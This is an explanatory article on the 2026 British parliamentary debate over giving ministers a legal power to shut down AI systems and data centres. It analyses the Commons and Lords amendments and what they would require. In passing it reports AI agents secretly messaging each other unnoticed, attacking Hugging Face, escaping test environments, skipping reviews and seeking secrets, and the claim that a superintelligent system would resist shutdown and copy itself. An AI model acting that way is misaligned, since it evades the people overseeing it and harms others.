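# The British debate over government kill switches for AI and connected systems

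## What is being proposed, by whom, and how far it has got

The British debate over AI "kill switches" concerns whether ministers should have a legal power to order the shutdown of an AI system, or the data centre that runs it, in an emergency, and whether companies should have to build AI systems so that they can be stopped. In 2026 a group of MPs and peers tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, a proposed law on protecting essential services from cyber-attack, and the Government refused. A related worry is that foreign manufacturers and cloud companies may be able to turn off devices and services on which Britain depends.

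### Data centres, models and weights

A data centre is a building full of computers that stores data and runs software for many customers at once. The Government's speaker called data centres "vast digital depots" when explaining the Bill to the House of Lords in July, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates. The speaker gave NHS patient records and financial systems as examples of what they hold. Data centres also run AI, so the chips that answer a chatbot's users may be in the same hall as a hospital's files.

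Developers train an AI model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months, and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's answers are good enough. Those numbers, saved as a file, are the model weights. Running the finished model takes much less computing power. An operator loads the weights onto some chips, and the model can then answer requests. Anybody with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, and it can run in many places at once. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and sell access to the model.

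Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and let it work through a long series of steps by itself. Such a system is usually called an AI agent, and agents caused much of the alarm of 2026. In July around 1,200 agents that the American company OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, and did so for several days without anyone noticing, although they should have had no contact with one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, a legal briefing on the Bill.

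A chatbot used in Britain may run in a data centre abroad, perhaps in Ireland or Virginia. Hosting an application locally does not ensure that its AI model is local too. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot points out that an application running in Frankfurt may still call a model hosted elsewhere. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in an October speech that much of the technology that will shape the economy, public services and national security "is being developed outside this country", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. An order to a British data centre could therefore stop a model from training or running there while a copy abroad kept running. Supporters of the shutdown power and the Government disagree about how much such an order could achieve.

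### How a proposal gets into a Bill

A Bill is a proposed law. It must pass the House of Commons, whose members (MPs) are elected, and the House of Lords, whose members (peers) are mostly appointed. It becomes an Act when the monarch gives Royal Assent, which is now a formality. This Bill revises the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* (2026) describes its purpose as defending the services people need "to switch on lights, turn on the tap to safe water" and rely on the NHS. The Bill would extend the rules to large data centres, firms that manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances, and larger companies that provide remote IT support. It was not about AI, and Mondaq notes that some critics thought the first draft had missed an opportunity by setting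 no standards for AI.

Members who want to change a Bill table amendments. An amendment can alter a single figure, delete a line or insert a new clause, which is a self-contained piece of law with its own number. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 4 September, includes one that would change a "5" to a "3", so that ministers would have to report on the law every three years instead of every five. Others run to several pages. Some sponsors describe their amendments as "probing", which means that they chiefly want the minister to explain something. Tabling an amendment does not commit anyone else to supporting it, so the fact that a kill-switch amendment has been tabled is little evidence that it will pass.

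A Bill goes through the same stages in both Houses. Members debate its principle at second reading and go through the text clause by clause in committee. The whole House can make further changes at Report stage, and third reading is the last debate before the Bill moves on. The Lords committee for this Bill was a Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber and is open to any peer. It does not vote, so a change goes through only if nobody present objects. A peer who meets opposition has to bring the proposal back at Report stage and try to win a vote. Once the second House has finished, the Bill returns to the first, which can accept, reject or rework the changes, and the text may go back and forth until the two agree.

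At Report stage in the Commons, the Speaker selects amendments and groups related ones into a single debate, and only a few of them then go to a vote. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) opens with an MP formally moving one clause and the Chair reading out a list of others to be discussed with it. MPs can therefore debate a new clause at length without ever deciding on it, as happened with the shutdown power.

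The amendments give that power to "the Secretary of State", the title of most ministers who head a department. Statutes seldom specify which one, and responsibility for this Bill changed in 2026. In June, UK Parliament (2026) still listed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under Liz Kendall, as its sponsor. That department has since been abolished, and the Bill now belongs to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In September the Government also moved to let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, by custom the senior minister at the Cabinet Office, use the Bill's national security powers. The Cabinet Office announced the refusal of a kill switch.

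### Supporters, campaigners and ministers

The Commons proposal came from Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP from Leeds. Eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. They included Labour's John McDonnell and Dawn Butler and the Conservatives George Freeman, a former science minister, and Desmond Swayne. The political range of the backers is more impressive than their number, because McDonnell and Swayne come from opposite ends of British politics. Eleven is a small share of the 650 MPs, and the Government did not back the proposal.

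ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, helped Sobel devise the amendment and has publicised it since. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the group especially welcomes that the clause would put a definition of superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) into law, possibly for the first time anywhere. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, who previously worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that Britain is not sovereign over AI unless it can "pull the plug" on threats that arise on its own soil.

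For ControlAI and Sobel, the emergency power is part of a larger programme. In September Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to the BBC (quoted in TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Readers who see the two reported together may take them for one proposal, but someone could easily support the emergency power and oppose the Bill.

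In the Lords the sponsor was Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, who called the power a "vital safety net" and said that ministers should use it only as a last resort. The list of 4 September shows that he was among the peers who tabled the most amendments to the Bill, including some on codes of practice and recognised security standards. The list also refers to a new clause that would give powers of inspection and enforcement to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, tabled three amendments on AISI's legal powers.

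Supporters of AISI argue that it needs such powers because it has none. The Government set it up in 2023, and it depends on companies choosing to cooperate, so it can warn ministers that a model is dangerous only if the developer lets it examine the model. This arrangement looked fragile in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that the American company Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations. By October AISI again had access to the major American models before their release, according to ITPro.

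Some of the British computing industry supported the idea. Mark Boost, chief executive of the cloud provider Civo, called emergency powers over AI systems and data centres "a necessary safeguard" in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He added that Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies, with which Civo competes, already hands them a kill switch over British infrastructure. The same article cites a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells private email and storage, in which 74 per cent of respondents worried about losing access to services. That survey concerned the risk that the American government might cut off cloud services to European businesses, so it doesn't measure whether the British public wants its own ministers to hold a switch.

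Narayan has been the Government's main voice. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* (2026) shows that Narayan was a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest rank of minister, at the Bill's second reading in January. By September the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. In the Lords, Baroness Lloyd of Effra handles the Bill for the Government and tabled the Government's amendments, including those extending ministers' powers to give orders on national security grounds.

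### From November 2025 to December 2026

The Government introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It had its second reading on 6 January 2026 and went through a committee of MPs in February. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, sent the committee written evidence, as did Microsoft and the data centre operator VIRTUS. Separately, MPs debated AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber that cannot change the law, and peers debated superintelligence in January 2026.

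Sobel's amendment, new clause 12, followed in the spring. It would have let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system that posed a "catastrophic risk", and obliged operators to install the equipment needed to comply. It attracted notice partly because, in April, Anthropic had given selected technology companies access to an earlier version of Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of security flaws in software, some of them unnoticed for years. The parliamentary session then ended, and the Bill was carried over into the next one and reprinted on 14 May.

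The Commons held Report stage and third reading on 16 June. MPs debated new clause 12 but did not vote on it. They voted on three other amendments, including new clause 13, which would have required a strategy for reducing Britain's dependence on foreign technology. It lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A shutdown power without ministers' support would probably have lost by a similar margin.

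The Bill reached the Lords on 17 June and had its second reading on 14 July. The attack on Hugging Face also happened in July, so peers had a vivid example when they began Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September. At those sittings, Clement-Jones proposed the Lords version of the power, arguing that the Government lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown.

The subject reached the front pages the following week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent. On Wednesday 9 September Burnham told the Commons that Narayan's promotion had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government. The Government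 rejected the call for a kill switch on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them abroad, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). Officials added that the Government was still considering narrower measures.

On 12 October the Government announced that it would look at strengthening the Bill against AI-related risks to hospitals and utilities, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, replied that the package contained no new regulatory power and no timetable. On 19 October the Government tabled an amendment that would let it gather information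 about cyber incidents involving AI, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Peers accepted it into the Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would reach AI companies anywhere in the world.

Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that the Government lost two votes in the Lords in October. The votes were on regular reviews of whether the law works and on a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security, neither of which would let anybody switch off an AI system.

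The Bill went back to the Commons on Tuesday 24 November. *Cyber security*, an opinion article by Miller, the technology chief of an AI security company, describes MPs that day debating a text that included the new AI clause. This is the final phase, in which the two Houses settle their remaining differences, and press coverage up to early December mentions no Royal Assent. The shutdown power is not among those differences, because ministers rejected it and peers' two victories were on other issues. The ThoughtSpot executive wrote in November that "the proposal is gone." At this stage the Houses can generally debate only changes that one of them has already made, so a supporter would struggle to bring the power back in this Bill.

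In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator that could pause risky training and suspend services with uncontrollable risks. A standing regulator would give the order, rather than a minister in an emergency as in Sobel's clause. The Government does not have to accept the committee's recommendations. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a Commons debate on AI risks and argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology.

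On Friday 27 November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs the following Monday that the speed of the attack pointed to AI tools, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. AISI had written to Burnham on the Sunday to warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it stressed how uncertain this was.

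Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and set out four "guardrails". One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Burnham hopes to secure this through an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

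## What "kill switch" means in this debate

People in the British debate use "kill switch" for five different things, some of which they want and some of which they fear. Both kinds came up in a Commons sitting on 16 June. The UK Parliament transcript records one MP warning that many imported connected devices "contain kill switches" that could devastate industries such as energy. The same debate covered new clause 12, Sobel's proposal to give ministers a switch of their own. The two MPs' aims are compatible, since the ministers' switch would be different from the ones the first MP wanted to take away from foreign manufacturers.

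Uses of "kill switch" differ in what the switch stops, who can use it, and whether it is a legal right or a technical means. A legal right lets somebody give an order that others must obey. A technical means is whatever makes the machine stop, such as a circuit breaker, a command or a software update, and it works whether or not the person using it has a legal right to use it.

| Meaning | What it stops | Who can use it | Legal right or technical means |
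|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | A data centre, or an AI system running in one | A minister | Legal right |
| Shutdown equipment | A whole building, a group of machines or one customer's software | The company that runs the data centre | Technical means |
| Access block | The connection between British users and a service, which itself keeps running | Network operators or the service's provider | Technical means; the state needs a legal right to compel it |
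| Developer's switch | The developer's own model, on machines the developer controls | The developer | Technical means, usually backed by contract |
| Supplier's switch | A device or service on which somebody in Britain depends | The manufacturer or service company, perhaps under orders from its own government | Technical means |

The peer Clement-Jones asked for a shutdown order, arguing that the state has no quick legal way to compel "a physical or digital shutdown" (quoted in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). A physical shutdown cuts the power or closes the building. A digital shutdown stops particular software by command and leaves the rest of the building working, which matters if a hospital keeps its files there.

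Lawyers advising businesses tend to define a kill switch in technical terms. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article on the website of the north-east England industry group NEPIC, defines it as "any technical means of preventing access to technology". Its two examples are disconnecting a user from a data centre and shutting the data centre down. These have much the same effect on a business that loses its software, but they are very different if the worry is an AI agent attacking a power station, because the agent may still be running after its customers are disconnected.

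These meanings can also combine. In 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from foreigners. The government had the legal right to order this, and the company had the technical means to do it. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everybody, and from Britain's side the developer's switch became a supplier's switch.

### Four conditions for a shutdown that works

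A shutdown can work only if someone detects the danger, someone has the right to act, the means of stopping the system exist, and the system is within reach.

Detecting a problem is harder than the image of a red button suggests. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for days in July before anyone noticed. Miller, whose company sells AI security, describes monitoring the company's own agents and finding that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and, once, tried to fetch secrets from live systems, all 50 to 100 steps into a task. A minister would usually depend on a company to report such a problem. The Government's October amendment to the Bill should help, since it lets ministers gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. But ministers would get that information only after an incident, and Miller objects that companies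 would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the amendment would capture, the minister replied that the answer might have to come by letter.

The right to act is the only condition that a law creates directly. Once the legislation is in force, the minister may give the order and the recipient must obey it. Parliament can create this right without anyone buying equipment.

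A law can create the means of a shutdown only by requiring someone else to build them. New clause 12 would have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide a secure channel for the minister to use and hold regular emergency exercises, and would have made failure to do so a criminal offence (UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). These preparations take time, so if Parliament rushed through a shutdown power during an attack, ministers might have no quick way of using it. This is the best reason for legislating early. The cost of the equipment also matters, since operators would have to buy it whether or not an emergency ever came.

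A British law is most limited in its reach over companies abroad. Parliament can pass laws that apply to them, as Smith complains that the October amendment does, but a company in California with no British staff, property or customers has little reason to comply, however clear the wording.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a criminal group rents machines in a London data centre and uses them to run AI software that is breaking into hospital computers. Shutdown equipment already exists, at least in a crude form. The company that runs the building can cut power to those machines, and a cloud company can usually stop one customer's software by command. Either could act voluntarily today if persuaded that the danger was real. If Clement-Jones is right about the present law, it provides no shutdown order for cases where the company hesitates, disputes the evidence or does not answer the telephone.

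New clause 12 was meant for roughly this situation, but it covered only AI systems "made available" to many people in Britain or to essential services, which a criminal's private software is not. The Lords version dealt with this by extending the definition of an emergency to AI systems "operating from data centres" (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

If the same software ran in a Virginia data centre with the same equipment, the American authorities might have a right to order that equipment's use. British ministers would have neither the equipment nor the right. They could ask Washington or the American company for help, and they could try an access block, in which British networks refuse traffic from the machines in question. The block might protect the hospitals for a while, but the software would still be running and the attackers could send their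 traffic by another route. A shutdown order modelled on new clause 12 would make almost no difference, because the data centre would be beyond ministers' reach.

The third case is a model whose developer has published the weights, so that thousands of people run it on their own computers. Each owner can turn off their own copy, but nobody can turn off all of them or has a list of where they are. The developer gave up its switch when it published the weights. Ministers could have the file taken off British websites, which would slow the spread of new copies but leave existing ones running. Building a switch into the model beforehand would also be difficult. The NEPIC article points out that stopping software on a local machine requires outside access to that machine and an owner who doesn't disable the mechanism. A criminal would disable it. The means and the reach are both missing here, and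 a legal right adds little, except against the larger companies that run copies in British data centres.

The last case is a city bus whose maker can send it updates over the mobile network, and could send one that stops it from starting. This is a working supplier's switch. MPs raised the case on 16 June because of buses that Norway and Denmark had imported from China. The maker probably has no right to immobilise a city's transport, but that would not protect passengers if it did so. The city wants the reverse of what Sobel wants for data centres. It wants a bus that nobody outside can stop, or at least a way of disconnecting it. A minister's power to order a shutdown would provide neither, but an order telling the bus company to remove or disable the part that gives the maker access might help.

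### Bans, licences, recalls and stop notices

A ban on development differs from a kill switch because it applies before there is anything to switch off. Sobel has proposed both as separate measures. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, the MP calls the kill switch necessary but "not without its limits", because a superintelligent system built with today's methods would resist being shut down and copy itself. On this view, a kill switch would fail against the most dangerous system, so the only safe time to stop it is before anyone builds it. The ban is therefore partly a response to the switch's limits, and someone confident that a shutdown would always work would have less reason to support it. Sobel has since introduced the ban as a private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drew up. Such bills very rarely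 become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

A licence is permission to start, given only to companies that meet the regulator's conditions. New clause 12 would not have required operators to get permission before opening data centres or running AI in them. Its closest equivalent to a licence would have applied after a shutdown, when an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming.

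A recall applies to products that customers already have. The Government's own September amendments include a similar power, called "vendor-related directions". A minister could tell an organisation to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to remove or disable them, where they create a risk to national security (UK Parliament). This sort of order would help with the bus. Because it is addressed to the customer, it can work even when the supplier is in a country that ignores British law. It is slower than an emergency shutdown, because the minister normally has to consult both the customer and the supplier and allow a reasonable period for the work. The European Union's AI Act similarly allows authorities to order the withdrawal of a high-risk AI system in certain circumstances, although the NEPIC article notes that nobody yet knows how this would work when the system runs outside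 the EU.

A regulator usually issues a stop notice when a company has broken a rule, and the company must stop until it complies. A shutdown order does not require anyone to have done wrong. Under new clause 12, a minister could have closed a data centre whose operator had followed every rule, because a customer's AI system had caused the emergency. The clause's second power was closer to a stop notice. Regulations could have let ministers close premises and turn off systems if they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking, or was about to break, the rules on equipment and exercises.

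### Disagreements that are about different switches

The Government's refusal on 11 September is the clearest case of people talking past each other. The spokesperson's argument, as quoted by LBC, was about "blocking access to models in the UK". It is a good objection to an access block, but new clause 12 instead concerned data centres and the AI systems running in them. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel asking for the ability to "pull the plug" in the event of a dangerous AI cyber-attack or "the takeover of Britain's data centres". The Government's objection applies to software running in Virginia, but much less to software running in London, which a British minister could stop if the law allowed it.

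The remark fits the Lords version better. Clement-Jones extended the power beyond data centre operators to "AI providers", meaning anyone who makes an AI system available on a substantial scale. Such a provider might serve British customers from machines abroad. Ministers could order it to shut the system down, but the most they could expect from a reluctant company is that it would stop serving Britain, which amounts to an access block. The Government therefore had a fair point about one part of the proposal but presented it as an answer to the whole.

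Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also rejected the idea, saying that "switching off access" to a model in an emergency would do little to protect a country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Here too the switch is an access block, and the danger also differs from the one Clement-Jones described, which was a runaway system damaging British infrastructure. It is quite possible that Kokotajlo is right about American superintelligence and that Clement-Jones is right that ministers lack a power they would need in a smaller emergency.

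Some of the confusion comes from treating a minister's switch and a company's switch as the same thing. The ThoughtSpot executive writing in TechRadar rejects "a single switch, flipped by a minister or a CISO" (a company's head of information security). The executive argues that a large organisation runs thousands of models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one misbehaving agent would do more harm than the agent, and recommends being able to withdraw one agent's access to one system. This is sensible advice for a company, but it also describes a kind of switch, a small and precise one. The executive adds that no emergency power would have prevented two of this year's incidents, including the upload of more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public software library. That is probably true, but a shutdown power is meant to cut short incidents that have already begun.

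Boost, the cloud executive who welcomed the emergency power while warning of a foreign kill switch, knowingly used two of the meanings together in ITPro. A minister's power to close a London data centre would not remove the foreign kill switch. It could make some customers more nervous, because they would then depend on the restraint of two governments.

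## What the proposed power would let ministers order

If Parliament had passed new clause 12, ministers would still have had no power to shut anything down when the Bill became law. Under the text that UK Parliament published in June, regulations "may confer" last-resort powers on the Secretary of State. Regulations are detailed rules that a minister drafts under an existing Act and puts before Parliament, which can usually accept or reject them but not rewrite them. The word "may" meant that ministers would not have had to make any. The Government, which disliked the idea, could have complied by publishing only the guidance and six-monthly reports that the clause required.

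Any regulations a minister made would have had to place duties on data centre operators, so a minister could not have taken the power to give orders without also requiring operators to prepare to obey them. The clause left much else open, including how quickly an operator must act and which sites needed which equipment.

Governments often legislate this way, and it is useful when the technology changes every few months, but peers tend to be warier of it. Clement-Jones tabled amendments to stop ministers from rewriting parts of the Act by regulation. Another of his amendments, in UK Parliament's list of 4 September, would have made ministers consult the public for at least eight weeks before making many of the regulations under the Bill, unless the matter was urgent. Ministers would then have had to get the rules through both Houses, and operators would have had to install the equipment, so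 the first lawful shutdown order could easily have been a year away.

### A whole data centre or one AI system

The regulations could have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre". The clause did not require the minister to try shutting down a single system before shutting down a whole data centre and cutting off customers who had nothing to do with the emergency.

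The definition of an AI system was broad. It covered any machine-based system that can infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, digital content, recommendations or decisions, or how to influence a physical or virtual environment, in pursuit of some objective. The wording is close to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Chatbots meet it, as do a bank's fraud detector and the software that suggests films to a streaming customer. A payroll program that applies fixed rules does not, because it infers nothing. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so the limits on the power had to come from the test for an emergency and the phrase "used or deployed".

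That phrase covered only systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which excluded some of the systems that caused the most alarm in 2026. ITPro reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies. A developer has usually not made a system available to the public while still testing it. A minister could not have ordered the shutdown of such a system alone, and would have had to use the order against the whole data centre. Even that order was doubtful, because the clause's definition of an emergency also required an AI system that was already "used or deployed".

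A model still in training raises the same problem. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote, according to Computer Weekly, that the power would help if the Government believed that superintelligent AI was "being developed on UK soil". The text gives that claim little support, because a shutdown order could not have reached a company that kept its most powerful system in-house and had not yet caused any damage with it.

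The word "superintelligent" appears in the clause only in the list of subjects for ministers' six-monthly reports. There the clause describes systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI welcomed this as a legal definition, but it reads more like an example. It would have had no bearing on whether a minister could give an order.

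### What an operator would have to build

Operators would have had to install the "technical infrastructure necessary for compliance". The clause did not describe that infrastructure, and what an operator would need in practice depends on how much of the data centre it controls.

A cloud company owns the computers and the software that allocates them to customers, so its engineers can use commands to suspend a customer's account, cancel the customer's access keys and stop the customer's programs. But cloud software restarts failed programs automatically, sometimes on a different machine, so a stopped program may be running again a minute later. To keep it stopped, the engineers have to remove the standing instruction to run it from every place where the customer has left one.

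Other operators are closer to landlords. In an arrangement called colocation, they rent out space, electricity and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. The operator controls the building but cannot log in to the machines, and often cannot tell which of them are running AI. It can cut power to a customer's racks (the cabinets that hold the computers) or unplug the network cables. Such an operator would struggle to carry out an order that named only an AI system, because it would first have to find out whose software it was and which racks it was on. New clause 12 placed its duties on the data centre operator alone, so the customer, who had that information, had no duty to prepare.

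Customers also share hardware, so cutting power to one server may stop several customers' programs. A developer can load a single large AI model onto a group of chips and use it to answer thousands of businesses at once. If one of those businesses is a criminal front and another is a hospital using the model to summarise patients' notes, the developer can block the criminals' account in moments. But the data centre operator usually sees one large program and could stop it only for everybody.

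Cutting the power to a whole data centre takes more than disconnecting it from the grid. Batteries carry the load until diesel generators start, and the generators can run for a long time on stored fuel. Many racks also have two separate supplies, and an operator would have to isolate every source. Many sites already have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires and electrical accidents, that cuts the supply to a hall at once. Programs then have no time to save their work, so data can be corrupted, and some equipment may fail when the power returns. An orderly shutdown avoids most of this damage but might take hours on a large site. In an attack on hospitals, that delay could matter more than the data. The regulations would have had to settle which kind of shutdown a minister could demand.

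The other preparations were a secure line to the minister and regular exercises. Staff who receive an instruction to turn off a building need to know that it is genuine, and the line has to work when attackers have disabled email and telephones. Few operators would cut the power to a hall full of paying customers for practice. Most would probably test the line, the decision-making and perhaps a few spare racks, leaving the hardest step, the shutdown itself, unrehearsed.

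The clause did not specify who would decide whether an operator had done enough after a shutdown to be "allowed to resume operations", or how long the decision could take. The obvious way for a landlord to prevent a repeat would be to evict the customer responsible, but a cloud company whose own software was at fault might need weeks to fix it.

### Failing to prepare and refusing to obey

The offence in new clause 12 covered only the duties to prepare, so an operator who skipped an exercise could have committed a crime. Oddly, as the clause was worded, an operator who installed all the equipment, held every exercise and then ignored the minister's order would not have committed this offence. Ministers could have closed the gap by adding a duty to obey in the regulations, because the list of duties was open-ended.

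The gap also affected ministers' power to close premises and turn systems off, because that power depended on the offence of failing to prepare. The regulations could have extended that power to anybody the minister designated, and to "any other action necessary" to control the risk. If a well-prepared operator refused an order, ministers would have needed either the extra duty in the regulations or a court order.

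The clause did not mention entering the building. Its drafters presumably meant "any other action" to cover that, but British courts are reluctant to read a right of entry into general words, so an explicit right would have been safer. Officials who got inside would have had more trouble than the landlord in finding one customer's software among thousands of machines, because they would not have known the site. Without help from the staff, their only realistic choice would have been to turn off the whole hall.

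### The Lords version

Clement-Jones tabled the Lords amendment with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Kidron, who belongs to no party, is best known for campaigning on children's safety online. Harding, a Conservative, ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015. The running list that UK Parliament published on 26 August places their new clause after clause 29 of the Bill. Running lists do not number amendments, but theirs came before 92C, the first amendment on the list of 4 September.

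Much of the text copies Sobel's word for word. The largest change is that AI providers would also have duties to prepare. A company offering a widely used chatbot would need its own shutdown mechanism, secure line to the minister and exercises. This improves on the Commons version because it puts a duty on the people who know where the software is running. A colocation landlord and its AI tenant would both have to prepare, and the minister could give the order to whichever could act more precisely.

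The amendment also drops the requirement that a data centre have "used or deployed" the AI system. Ministers could order the shutdown of any AI system that was available on a substantial scale, including one a company ran in its own offices. The sponsors' explanatory note is narrower, describing a system deployed on that scale "in data centers". If the two conflicted, the wording of the clause would normally prevail.

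The peers added penalties, which Sobel's text had lacked. A person who failed to make the required preparations could go to prison for up to two years after a Crown Court trial, or for up to six months after conviction in a lower court, and either court could impose a fine as well or instead. The addition left a cross-reference out of date. The duty to give an operator written notice after officials have closed its premises still refers to subsection (6), but in the Lords version that subsection contains the penalties, and the power to close premises is in subsection (7). Peers could easily have corrected this later, but the text as tabled was not ready to become law.

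In both versions, the narrower of the two orders applies only to AI systems available on a substantial scale. The Lords definition of an emergency covers any AI system operating from a data centre, so an unreleased system that escaped from testing could count, but a minister could stop it only by ordering the shutdown of the whole data centre, with everything else in it.

Clement-Jones argued in September that the amendment would stop a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", ITPro reported. But its wording requires at least one important computer system to have been compromised already, so ministers could have used the power to stop an attack from spreading but not to prevent the first break-in.

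Two neighbouring amendments in the UK Parliament list would have allowed earlier intervention. One, from the same three peers, would have required certain AI products to show that they could not cross a set of "red lines", including evading human oversight or shutdown. AISI would have had to assess and approve each product before anyone offered it in Britain. The other, from Clement-Jones alone, would have let AISI set safety standards for the most advanced systems and make providers suspend any system that fell short. Together with the shutdown power, these would have formed a fairly complete scheme in which AISI kept dangerous systems off the market and ministers dealt with any that got through. However, the red-lines amendment applied only to AI products that count as "relevant digital services" under the existing rules, and Kidron and Clement-Jones had tabled another amendment to find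 out whether any AI models do.

### What it would cost

The clause's sponsors argue that compliance would cost very little and would affect only a handful of sites. The cost claim is plausible for large cloud companies, which can already stop a customer's software. Their new expense would mostly be staff time for exercises and for having someone with the authority to act available at any hour. Landlords would have more to do, because they would need to find out which tenants run AI, keep that record up to date and, on some older sites, rewire the supply so that they could isolate one tenant. Designing a new building to allow this is much cheaper than adapting an old one. New clause 12 would have gone some way towards encouraging such designs by requiring ministers to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to help operators comply.

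The phrase "handful of sites" fits what the sponsors intended better than what they wrote. The duties covered data centres "used for the training, deployment or operation of AI systems", and under the clause's definition a single customer with a fraud detector is enough to bring a data centre within them. Few large data centres could truthfully say they have no such customer. The Bill's ordinary security rules have size thresholds, measured in megawatts of electrical load, but it is unclear whether new clause 12 adopted them along with the Bill's definition of a data centre. Even if it did, those thresholds were not written to identify the few sites that run the most powerful AI.

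Ministers could have made the sponsors' claim true by limiting the duties to sites with very large numbers of AI chips. The proposed AISI powers are similarly limited to "frontier" systems, which ministers would define by criteria such as the computing power used in training. The sponsors of the shutdown power could have set a similar threshold for the duties on operators. This would have met much of the objection on cost, but it would have left out smaller sites where a criminal might rent a few machines.

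There is little evidence from the industry. Mark Boost's support for the power suggests that at least one cloud company, Civo, was not worried about the cost. But compliance would be cheapest for companies like Civo, and Civo may gain if customers become more worried about its foreign rivals. The evidence that VIRTUS sent to MPs in February predates the clause. The Government's impact assessments, which UK Parliament lists for November 2025 and May 2026, cover the Government's own Bill, and a backbench amendment does not need one. The sponsors' estimate therefore has no official costing to support it.

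### Sobel's separate Bill

New clause 12 would have let developers train any model in a British data centre, provided the operator was ready to shut the data centre down. TechRadar reported in September on both this clause and a ban on superintelligent AI that Sobel was planning. The ban would make it illegal to build such a system, even if it never harmed anyone.

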